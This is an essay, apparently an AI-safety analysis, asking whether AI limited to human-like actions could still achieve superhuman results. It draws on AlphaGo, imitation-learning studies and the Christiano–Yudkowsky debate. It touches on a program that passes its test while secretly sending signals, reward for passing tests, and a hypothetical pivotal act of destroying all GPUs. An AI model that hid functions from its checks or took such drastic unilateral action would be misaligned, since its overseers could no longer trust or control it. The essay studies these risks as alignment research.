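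AlphaGo may not have needed the move. Google DeepMind credits the move with helping to win the game, but AlphaGo won three other games in the match, and a version limited to more common moves might also have beaten Lee.

### Learning without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no model of human play. It began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. A single network estimated both the prior probability of each move and who would win. Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a better choice than the network alone would have made. The network was then trained to match the search's choices and predict the winners, and the improved network was used for the next round of games.

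AlphaGo's human prior gave a strange move the same low probability each time the position came up. In AlphaGo Zero, if the search finds that a strange move works, training raises the move's prior, so later searches reach it sooner. The designers also added random noise to the priors at the start of each search during training. The noise made up a quarter of the total and was spread unevenly over about 360 possible moves, so even a move to which the network gave almost no probability got an average prior of about 1 in 1,450.

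After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee and won them all. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it also had a better network design, so this result alone doesn't show how much human knowledge had held AlphaGo back. To isolate the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games. They found that two changes were each worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points above the version that played Lee, so the design may account for most of the difference.

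AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same design and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and kept some hand-made features. It still far surpassed people, beating top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games, beat Master 89–11 after 40 days and 29 million games of training. Master's later training was free to move away from human play, so its record is weak evidence about systems that have to stay close to it.

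AlphaGo Zero learned without seeing any human games, yet its network's first choice matched the professional's move in 51.3% of positions, compared with 54.3% for a network trained to imitate people. These figures do not measure how strange the network's choices were in the other positions. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

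AlphaZero extended the method to chess, with a similar result. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for ideas that human players use and found many close matches that had formed during training. Much of what people know about these games is apparently what any strong player would have to learn. The programs differ from people in what they found beyond this shared knowledge, which raises the question of whether people could learn it too.

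### What professionals absorbed

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. A move that didn't reduce it scored 100, and one that reduced it by three percentage points scored 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

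Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it produced a sequence of moves that appeared in no earlier game in the records. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards they still scored lower on average, but only by about 0.09 points, because their quality had risen by 1.1 points while that of other moves had risen by 0.6.

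Memorizing the programs' moves may explain part of the players' improvement, but apparently not all of it. Shin and colleagues found that even the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, improved. Moves after move 20 also improved, and by then 99% of games had left every recorded sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. The study cannot show that the programs caused the change, although the timing makes other explanations hard to find.

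Their measure of novelty applies to sequences of moves, and a common move can complete a sequence that nobody has played. The measure therefore cannot show how many of the new moves were rare in the way Move 37 was. Still, the records show that the human repertoire changes. A base policy trained on games from 2021 would differ from one trained on games from 2015, so a system limited to human-like moves would have somewhat different moves to choose from. In this case, though, people had unrestricted programs to learn from.

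In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examined more directly whether experts can learn a chess program's ideas. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from inferior lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter removed concepts that human games could represent as well as AlphaZero's games.

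Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
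| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no control group, the result is only suggestive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

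The grandmasters' score before any teaching may matter more for restricted systems. They found a quarter of the moves unaided, even though the researchers had selected these concepts for being absent from human play. The best players could evidently find many of AlphaZero's moves themselves, at least when they had plenty of time and knew there was something to find.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. With the pawn advanced, AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Otherwise, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues found novelty in how AlphaZero combined them.

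### What Go provides that other fields lack

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the complete rules of Go. From the rules, the program could work out without error the legal moves in any position, the position that would follow each move, and the winner of any finished game. It could therefore examine thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move. It could also lose millions of games in training with no consequence beyond the computing time used.

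Drug researchers have no equivalent of the rules of Go that would let a program simulate exactly what a new compound will do in a patient over ten years, and each real trial is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Suppose a model rates 10,000 unusual compounds, only one of which works. If it rates that one as excellent, but also 1% of the others, the researcher gets one cure among about a hundred false leads. When a Go program overrates a strange move, further simulations usually show how the opponent would refute it, but a drug model's errors may have to be corrected by the trials.

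DeepMind also had no safety reason to restrict which moves its programs played, because no move in Go can hurt anyone outside the game. Outside Go, an action that people almost never take may be a brilliant discovery, or people may avoid it for a good reason that the system's score doesn't measure.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is more confident that the lesson of AlphaGo applies beyond Go. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he describes Move 37 as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. The case is strongest in fields such as mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a result, just as the rules of Go determine who won.

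## How ordinary steps combine into results no human has reached

AlphaZero's queen sacrifice combined old ideas in a new way. People who think a restricted system would be enough expect many valuable results to come from this kind of recombination, in which each step is ordinary for humans but the arrangement is new and the result is unprecedented. A system might average out people's mistakes, join parts of different people's work, filter a huge number of attempts, do more work than people have time for, or divide a project among many workers. Most of these methods also need something to pick out the good steps or put them in order, and that part may not be human-like at all.

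### Averaging out mistakes

A system trained only to imitate people can outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next characters in transcripts of chess games from Lichess. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. The training data for three of the models included only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above the highest-rated players in its training data, a lead that usually means winning more than nine games in ten.

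The models played this well only at a low temperature. At a temperature of one, a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. This is like picking a person at random from the training data before every move and playing what that person would play. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can't do better on average than the best of those people. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which amounts to taking a vote among those people.

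Suppose 40% of players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would be split evenly among six different mistakes. A model at a temperature of one gets the position right 40% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it gets the position right every time. But if 45% of players would make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move, and the model at a temperature near zero gets the position wrong every time.

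This may be why the third model didn't surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make many different mistakes, which cancel out, while the mistakes of somewhat stronger players are more alike. They found that the stronger players' choices in common positions were less varied.

Avoiding slips matters a lot in a long project. Someone who gets each of a hundred steps right 99% of the time will complete all of them without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Voting can reduce slips, but it always selects the most popular choice, so it would never have found Move 37. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

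### Combining what different people know

The proof about averages assumes that everyone is equally likely to have answered every question. In practice, people write mostly about what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what a model can gain from this. They made up a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

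A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when each expert knew a random fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest. In another experiment, people outside a field shared the same misconceptions about it, so a simple vote would often have picked the wrong answer. The model still became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts who wrote mainly about their own fields, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

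The experiment closest to recombination used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the question would be where the company's founder was born. The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When Abreu and colleagues had it first write down the intermediate fact, such as the founder's name, it got more than 60% right. Writing that fact down splits the question into two, each of which a single expert could answer.

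In this experiment, the question indicated which two facts to join. A researcher looking for a new treatment usually doesn't know which facts to join, and a million known facts form about 500 billion pairs, most of them useless. Abreu and colleagues also note that their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Joining parts of different demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning is a way to decide which parts to join using only recorded behavior. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines trajectory stitching as combining good parts of different trajectories into a better policy than any single demonstration shows.

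In a simple example, a three-by-three grid has a prize worth 10 points on its east square, and each step subtracts 1 point. The record contains two walks. One goes from the northwest corner through the north square, the center and the south square to the southwest corner, and finds nothing. The other goes from the west square through the center to the east square and wins the prize. Nobody has walked from the northwest corner to the prize.

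The learner works backward from the prize. The center is one step away, so going east from it is worth 9 points. Going south from the center means two more steps and no prize, which is worth −2. The north square is one step from the center, so it is worth 8 points, and the northwest corner is worth 7. Starting from that corner, the learner follows the first walk to the center and the second walk from there to the prize, so every step it takes is one that somebody took from the same square.

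An imitator that bases its move only on its current square goes east from the center half the time, because half of the recorded walkers did. An imitator that uses its whole path does worse. If it came from the northwest corner, it goes south, because every recorded walker from that corner did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this weakness in the Decision Transformer, a model trained to imitate recorded sequences. The model may not reliably produce a combination of steps that no single recorded sequence contains in full.

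In *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared stitching with plain imitation in simulated mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. Their planner generates several short, overlapping segments at once and adjusts each to fit its neighbors, with the first fixed at the start and the last at the goal. The data came from *OGBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for offline learning, and consisted of walks generated by computer programs. None of these walks covered more than four blocks, while the tests required routes of up to 30.

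| Maze | Success rate of plain imitation | Success rate of the stitching planner |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 45% | 96% |
| Large | 3% | 86% |
| Giant | 0% | 65% |

The planner did this well partly because it could make a new plan whenever the robot strayed from the old one. Without replanning, its success rate in the giant maze was only 27%. Luo and colleagues warn that small errors can add up over a long chain of segments until the plan is impossible to carry out.

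Stitching may benefit more from varied demonstrators than from skilled ones. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang trained a system to schedule factory jobs using only records of mediocre schedules. It matched or beat the methods that produced the records. It also learned more from records of random schedules than from those of a stronger method, because the random ones covered more of the possible choices. But factory scheduling suits this approach unusually well, since the system can calculate exactly how much each decision lengthens the schedule. In most other fields where researchers have compared kinds of records, random ones are the worst to learn from.

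In any field, the records have to cover the necessary steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital learning from its past patients' records. If the best treatment leads to situations that never occur in those records, no algorithm can reliably improve on past practice there. In the grid, the learner could not find out about a bigger prize in the northeast corner, even though it would be only one step from the north square.

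An AI can learn rare steps, but it needs far more data to do so. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how far imitation and offline reinforcement learning can fall short of the best policy. When the demonstrators are imperfect, part of the limit for imitation remains however much data there is, because the imitator copies their flaws. The limit for offline reinforcement learning shrinks toward zero as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes a step and how often that step appears in the data. If the best policy always takes a step that people take once in 10,000 times, this ratio is 10,000, and the same guarantee requires roughly 10,000 times as much data as it would if people always took the step.

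The grid example also depends on the two walks crossing at the center. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) points out that such crossings are rare in realistic tasks. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. When paths don't cross, the learner has to recognize that two situations are similar enough for a step that worked in one to work in the other.

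In one experiment, programs learned to move boxes from one quarter of a board to a neighboring quarter. They were then tested on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could have done by making two familiar moves in a row. But a program might carry one box all the way before moving the others, creating an arrangement that never occurred in training. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. Larger neural networks helped more than a better choice of learning algorithm, so part of this weakness may shrink as models grow.

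### Filtering many attempts

Voting discards rare ideas, good or bad. A verifier, meaning anything that reliably distinguishes good results from bad, can keep the good ideas, but finding a one-in-a-million success still takes about a million attempts.

Checking the intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a project has ten stages, and at each one an expert would take the right step one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion times, so a system that can check only finished projects needs about that many attempts. If it can check each stage before going on, it needs about ten tries per stage, or a hundred in all. At ten minutes per check, a person would need about 17 hours for a hundred checks and more than 800,000 working years for ten billion.

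So a lot depends on whether anyone can recognize progress before the project is finished. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from earlier lines, but not that it brings the proof closer to the theorem. Mathematicians often get around this by dividing a proof into smaller theorems that are worth proving separately. If the value of an early step shows only at the end, the system again needs ten billion attempts.

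The checks also have to be very accurate. If the verifier in the example passes 1% of wrong steps, about 92% of the steps it accepts are right, and all ten are right only 42% of the time. With a hundred stages instead of ten, every accepted step would be right in only about one project in 5,500. A reliable check at the end would catch the failures, but the system would have to start again after each one.

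Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who doubts that people could check an AI's most important proposals, including its contributions to alignment research.

In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that it is easy to run a program and confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. Christiano proposed having a smarter AI examine both the work and the reasoning of the AI that produced it.

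Filtering human-like attempts limits this danger. Picking one program from a thousand makes a hidden transmitter at most a thousand times as likely as it is in a person's work. There is no such bound when reinforcement learning rewards a system for passing the test without limiting how far it may move from human behavior.

### Speed, copies and memory

A system could also get new results by doing much more ordinary work. For example, an AI might be as good as a human expert in some field and work ten times as fast, day and night. In a 720-hour month, each copy would do 7,200 hours of expert work. People work about 2,000 hours a year, so this is 3.6 years of work per copy, or 18,000 years for 5,000 copies. An institute with a thousand researchers would need 18 years to do as much.

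Few scientific questions have ever received that much attention. If an expert has one chance in a thousand of solving some problem in a year of work, the copies are almost certain to solve it within the month. If the chance is one in a million, they have slightly less than a 2% chance. If the problem requires an idea that no expert would ever have, the extra work doesn't help.

The copies can't do all their work at once, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes 1,000 years of expert work, and 1% of this, or ten years, consists of steps that each depend on the one before. The copies would finish the other 990 years of work in under two days, but the chain of dependent steps would take one copy about 83 days. Adding more copies would hardly help, while doubling their speed would cut the time almost in half. Neither would speed up physical processes such as cell growth.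 If the project needs six rounds of experiments in a row, and the cells in each round take two weeks to grow, it will take at least twelve weeks.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 independent experts are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If the voters are instead copies that all get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Giving the copies different instructions or background reading might help, but it would not correct an error they all learned in training.

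Together, 5,000 copies can also read and remember far more than any person. If a person reads one paper an hour, a copy working ten times as fast around the clock reads 240 a day, and 5,000 copies read 1.2 million. But a connection between two papers is easy to miss if different copies read them. The copies need good notes and a way to find the relevant ones, and the experiment on two-part questions suggests that they should write down their intermediate conclusions.

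People would take each of these steps, but combining them requires organization on a scale that few human projects have reached, although AI companies ran teams of thousands of agents on mathematical problems in 2026. Christiano thinks AI systems might understand the world less well than people do and make up for it with advantages such as speed.

### Division of labor

Christiano expects early transformative AI to complete impressive technological projects through division of labor. Developers would train systems on small tasks whose results they can quickly judge, then combine the resulting skills in large collaborative projects. Many people would take part at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work. Christiano is replying to Yudkowsky, who doubts that an AI could practice safe tasks millions of times and then safely apply what it learned to something like building nanotechnology.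 On Christiano's view, no single system has to do that, because each worker keeps doing the kind of task it was trained on.

Christiano also gives roughly even odds that training AI to imitate human thought will be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky thinks too much of human thinking is hidden for this to work. Christiano answers that developers can also use methods between copying each step of a person's reasoning and training only on final results.

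A forum commenter raised two doubts about such projects. First, people in an organization exchange information far more slowly than the parts of one brain do, so a team of narrow systems might perform worse than a single large model. Second, an unprecedented project might give some of the systems inputs unlike anything in their training. The commenter thought the second problem less serious, because designers could check for unusual inputs and ask a person to step in. But unusual inputs might be common on a new kind of project, and frequent interruptions would use up much of the time saved.

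Yudkowsky raised a more fundamental objection in the earlier exchange, to Christiano's proposal for capability amplification. Under that proposal, developers would combine many copies of a weak AI into a more capable system, train a new AI to imitate the whole system, and repeat the process. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each copy would work for at most a day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month.

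Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives from calculus. No worker has time to learn calculus, and no simple comparison would explain the method to someone who doesn't know calculus. He thought they could succeed only by following rules for manipulating symbols, and so carrying out the steps of a much more intelligent program that none of them understood.

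That would defeat the purpose of using human-like workers. A clerk who can't read the messages they encode can't refuse to send a harmful one. Likewise, the workers' good intentions wouldn't affect what the program did.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful program, but said the case for amplification had never assumed that good parts always make a good whole. The plan was to start with weak systems that do not search for harmful strategies and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search. Christiano also agreed amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as necessary, but expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into parts, and hoped to settle it with experiments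 on simple tasks.

The objection depends heavily on how long each worker lasts. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. The copies in the example above each get 3.6 years of working time in a month, which is plenty of time to learn calculus if they remember what they learn. Division of labor works well when at least one worker can understand each important idea. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, for example, but each part has an engineer who understands it. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to any idea that takes longer to learn than a worker lasts or can remember.

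### Human-like steps and what selects them

All of these methods can use steps that people would take, but they differ in whether people could also select and organize the steps.

| Method | What selects or organizes the steps | Whether people could do this part |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out mistakes | A vote | Yes |
| Joining parts of demonstrations | Estimates of how good each situation is | Only in simple cases |
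| Filtering attempts | A verifier | Yes, if there are few attempts and people can recognize success |
| Speed and copies | Managers who assign and collect the work | Yes, or human-like copies could |
| Division of labor | A plan for dividing the project | Yes, if someone understands how the parts fit together |

Managing the work doesn't seem to require anything beyond human behavior. With one manager for every ten copies at each level, 5,000 workers need about 556 managers, and copies that imitate good managers could fill these positions. Judging the work is harder, because copies that judge it themselves can recognize only what an expert would. Christiano offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification, and Yudkowsky answered that the rules of Go supply an outside standard. A system without such a standard can think for longer, but it can rely only on its own opinion to judge whether its answers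 are improving.

An outside standard can be safe without resembling human judgment. A proof checker, for example, applies a fixed set of simple rules that people can inspect. A neural network that estimates which of a million drug candidates will work is much harder to inspect, and it may score candidates highly because of features unrelated to curing anyone. Every laboratory step might then be routine for a human chemist, even though the choice of what to make depended entirely on the network.

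## The argument that human-like steps are not enough

Recombination works only if people could take each step. Several researchers think this requirement excludes what would make advanced AI most valuable, but their arguments support two different conclusions. One is that no person would take the valuable actions. The other is that people could take them, but an AI can't learn them by copying people. Swimming, for example, involves only human actions, but few people learn it by watching swimmers. Designers can get around the copying problem by training the system another way, while still limiting it to actions a person would take. But if no person would take the valuable actions, designers have to give up either that limit or the results those actions would produce.

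### A task large enough to matter

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, which MIRI hosts on its website. In several entries, he argues that building a weak, safe system is not enough. He expects that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. In his view, the first developer therefore has to use its AI to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal use. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

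He then argues that no weak system could do anything like this. If people knew how to stop every dangerous project, they could do it today without AI. They can't, partly because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. So the AI has to work out something people don't know and use it in a plan they couldn't have made. A system that can do that is no longer weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

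"People can't do it today" could mean that no amount of human work would be enough, or only that nobody has had the time. Yudkowsky himself accepts the second reading for alignment. He writes that human science could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the missing ideas to be simple, and compares them to ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU works much better in large neural networks than the more complicated function researchers had used for decades.

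A restricted system might be able to do a hundred years of work. At 3.6 years of work a month, one of the fast copies described earlier would do a hundred consecutive years in about 28 months, slightly longer than the two-year lead Yudkowsky expects. But Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, so thinking faster would not allow a second attempt.

Christiano doubts that any single decisive act is necessary. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is, and using up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise have exploited to grow explosively. Well before AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to be useful for proposing ideas, finding their flaws and suggesting changes.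 He also thinks existing states would correctly see a company with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, and that ordinary political influence is more likely to work.

Christiano expects AI's speed and low cost to transform the world well before AI understands much of it better than people do. He also claimed that human work on alignment would be obsolete by then, but later retracted this. He grants that AI will speed up the arrival of dangerous systems along with the research meant to make them safe, so AI's gradual help with that research might still come too late.

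Yudkowsky's argument is about what a system has to accomplish. Even if he is right, each action in the plan could be one that a person might take. But his argument is a strong objection to a limit that rules out whole plans people would almost never produce. If Christiano is right, a restricted system could help through many modest contributions, none of which would have to be something people would almost never produce.

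### The hidden part of human thought

Yudkowsky also argues in his list that when someone writes down an idea, the page records the words but not most of the mental activity that produced them, and that no dataset contains that activity. He concludes that training on human words alone probably can't produce a powerful system. He allows one exception, a system intelligent enough to figure out the people behind the words, but he says it would no longer be imitating human thought because it would do much of the thinking in its own way.

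A model may be able to learn an activity that its training data leaves out. Suppose it sees only multiplication problems and their answers, such as 17 × 24 = 408, without any working. It could memorize a few thousand of them, but there are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and learning to multiply takes far less storage than memorizing all the answers. A model trained on enough examples may therefore learn to multiply, though not necessarily by the method people use.

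Something like this happened with the small chess models. Two of them surpassed the players they learned from, although the transcripts recorded none of the players' calculations. Evidently, a model can learn some of the skill behind recorded behavior from the behavior alone. But those were amateur games, and a chess move takes much less unrecorded thought than a new scientific theory does.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a reason prediction might recover part of what the record omits. What people write depends on their circumstances, so a good predictor has to infer those circumstances. A model given the start of a research project and asked to predict the report written a year later must estimate what happened to the researcher in between. A longer gap leaves more to infer, with less help from the record.

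Christiano called Yudkowsky's conclusion fairly plausible but not at all obvious. In 2022 he gave roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be competitive, basing this on the previous five years of progress in language models. He also suggested that AI might learn much of how to think by predicting people, even if language is only a shallow shadow of thought, because prediction has extremely short feedback loops. A model gets feedback on its guess after each piece of text, while a system trained only on the final results of year-long projects would wait a year for each correction.

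In a footnote to the same essay, Christiano makes a point in Yudkowsky's favor. He notes that the human way of doing science, even when AI carries it out, may be much less efficient than training a network to find its own model of the world, which people can't read. AI systems might then inevitably understand things that people don't, even if the systems were trying to help people do science.

The thoughts missing from the written record are human thoughts. Their absence shows that copying words may be a poor way to learn useful actions, but not that those actions have to be non-human. The limits described earlier apply to what a system does, so they allow it to arrive at an ordinary action through reasoning unlike a person's. That suits designers who only want results, but it should worry those who hoped that a system that acts like a person would also think like one.

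### Learning that a frozen model cannot copy

People also change as they think. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and points out that most current AI systems don't have it built in. Developers normally fix a language model's weights, its adjustable numbers, before releasing it. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model with fixed weights cannot learn to imitate continual learning, however many examples it is given.

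One of Byrnes's examples is a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Suppose an imitator watches the program for a million moves, as it progresses from random to skilled play, and learns to predict each move. The developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes thinks it will not keep finding better strategies over the next ten million moves, though the original program might. The original improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect without changing any of its own. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would eventually identify the original's learning rule and run it, but no real computer can do that.

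Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate someone who has spent a month on an introduction to category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data include plenty of text by people who know the subject. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate someone who spends years building a field that doesn't appear in the data. If he is right, running thousands of fast copies for the equivalent of centuries would achieve much less than one would expect from the hours worked. Byrnes argues that a group of brilliant people sealed in a building for a hundred years would come out with whole new sciences, but a group of models with frozen weights would not.

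Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a set of training data, then train a language model from scratch on the rest. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its prompt. Could the model answer difficult questions that the textbooks don't directly cover, and develop the subject further? Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not.

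His reason is that a language model has limited serial depth, meaning it can perform only so many operations one after another. The model passes text through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. For example, an eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so the model has to work out what matrices are and how to multiply them before it can work out what eigenvectors are. In this case, its weights contain none of these ideas. A student would spend weeks getting familiar with matrices before moving on, but the model has to start again from the unfamiliar textbook each time it produces another piece of text.

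Commenters on the argument objected that a model can write down what it has worked out, and that this text goes back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 pieces of text can therefore perform a million operations in sequence instead of a hundred. But the last layers can pass their results to the first layers only through this text, and each piece, chosen from 100,000 options, conveys at most about 17 bits.

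Byrnes answered that notes are just more material to study. A student who could send her notes back in time to herself would not save much work, because her earlier self would still have to learn the concepts. One commenter replied that training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own first layers, try several of them, and notice which ones didn't help. The commenter added that automating AI research might not require much new conceptual learning, because models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science.

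Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and it would be hard to do cleanly. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove much of modern physics, statistics and computing, so a failure might only reflect missing background knowledge. Another commenter ran a far smaller experiment, training a network with a running memory to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 choices but continued to learn successfully up to the hundredth. So a fixed network can imitate some kinds of learning. But this rule requires tracking little more than a count and an average for each machine, which is much easier than tracking millions of changing weights.

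Developers can also update the weights, for example by adding a model's best work to its successor's training data every few months. Byrnes accepts that this would count as continual learning, but points out that the improvement would come from the updates and not from imitating a learner. He also doubts that language models left to themselves could add useful new concepts to their own weights this way.

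None of this shows that the valuable actions are non-human. People both invent and learn linear algebra. Very few of Arthur Cayley's contemporaries would have worked out the algebra of matrices as he did in the 1850s, but each line of his work was a human action. The limited serial depth also comes from the network's design, so an unrestricted model with frozen weights has the same problem.

If a restricted system does keep learning, it is hard to decide which person to compare it with. Compared with someone who has not studied the same material, the system will look less human with every new concept it learns. Its designers could instead compare it with someone who has studied for just as long, but they may then have to guess what a person would do after a thousand years of research.

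### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton also want systems that keep learning, but they begin with the supply of data. They wrote in 2025 that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be. They expect any fixed method of producing artificial data to fall behind as the system improves. They also claim that imitation alone probably can't reach superhuman intelligence in many important fields. This is narrower than Crouse's (2025) summary of their essay in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, which has them claiming that generative AI can't invent useful things.

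Silver and Sutton also think human judgment limits what a system can learn. Developers often train a system by asking an expert which of its answers is better, before anyone has tried them. The system then can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would have it learn from what happens when its answers are tried. A system that writes cake recipes could learn from what people report after eating the cakes, rather than from an expert's guess based on the recipe, and one that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

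To show how an AI that imitates human thought inherits its assumptions, they imagine training one on the ideas of different periods. An AI trained on ideas from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. One trained on ideas from 1,000 years ago would have reasoned in terms of God, from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. They argue that the AI could have moved from one way of thinking to the next only through contact with the real world.

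But people made every one of those transitions by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their theories. The example is good evidence that a system needs new observations, but no evidence that it has to behave in ways no scientist would.

A limit on actions does not restrict observations. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the world's responses to them. A given action has the same response probabilities whoever takes it, so these cancel out when one divides the system's probability by the human's. If an ordinary experiment gives a one-in-a-million result, seeing it uses up none of the system's ratio limit or KL budget. The system's next action counts against them only to the extent that it differs from what a person would do after seeing the same result.

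A restricted system can therefore learn a lot from experience, as long as it mostly tries things people would try. Physics World reported that Silver, in a talk in Heidelberg, compared AI that learns from human data to a student cramming for an exam. He recommended learning as a baby does, and showed a sped-up video of one picking up toys and putting them down, which is ordinary behavior for a baby.

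One part of Silver and Sutton's case does concern steps that people would not take. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect a self-taught system to find more efficient ones, perhaps calculating with continuous quantities instead of words. They mention that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. A limit would rule out such methods if it applied to every step of a system's reasoning, but not if it applied only to the finished answers.

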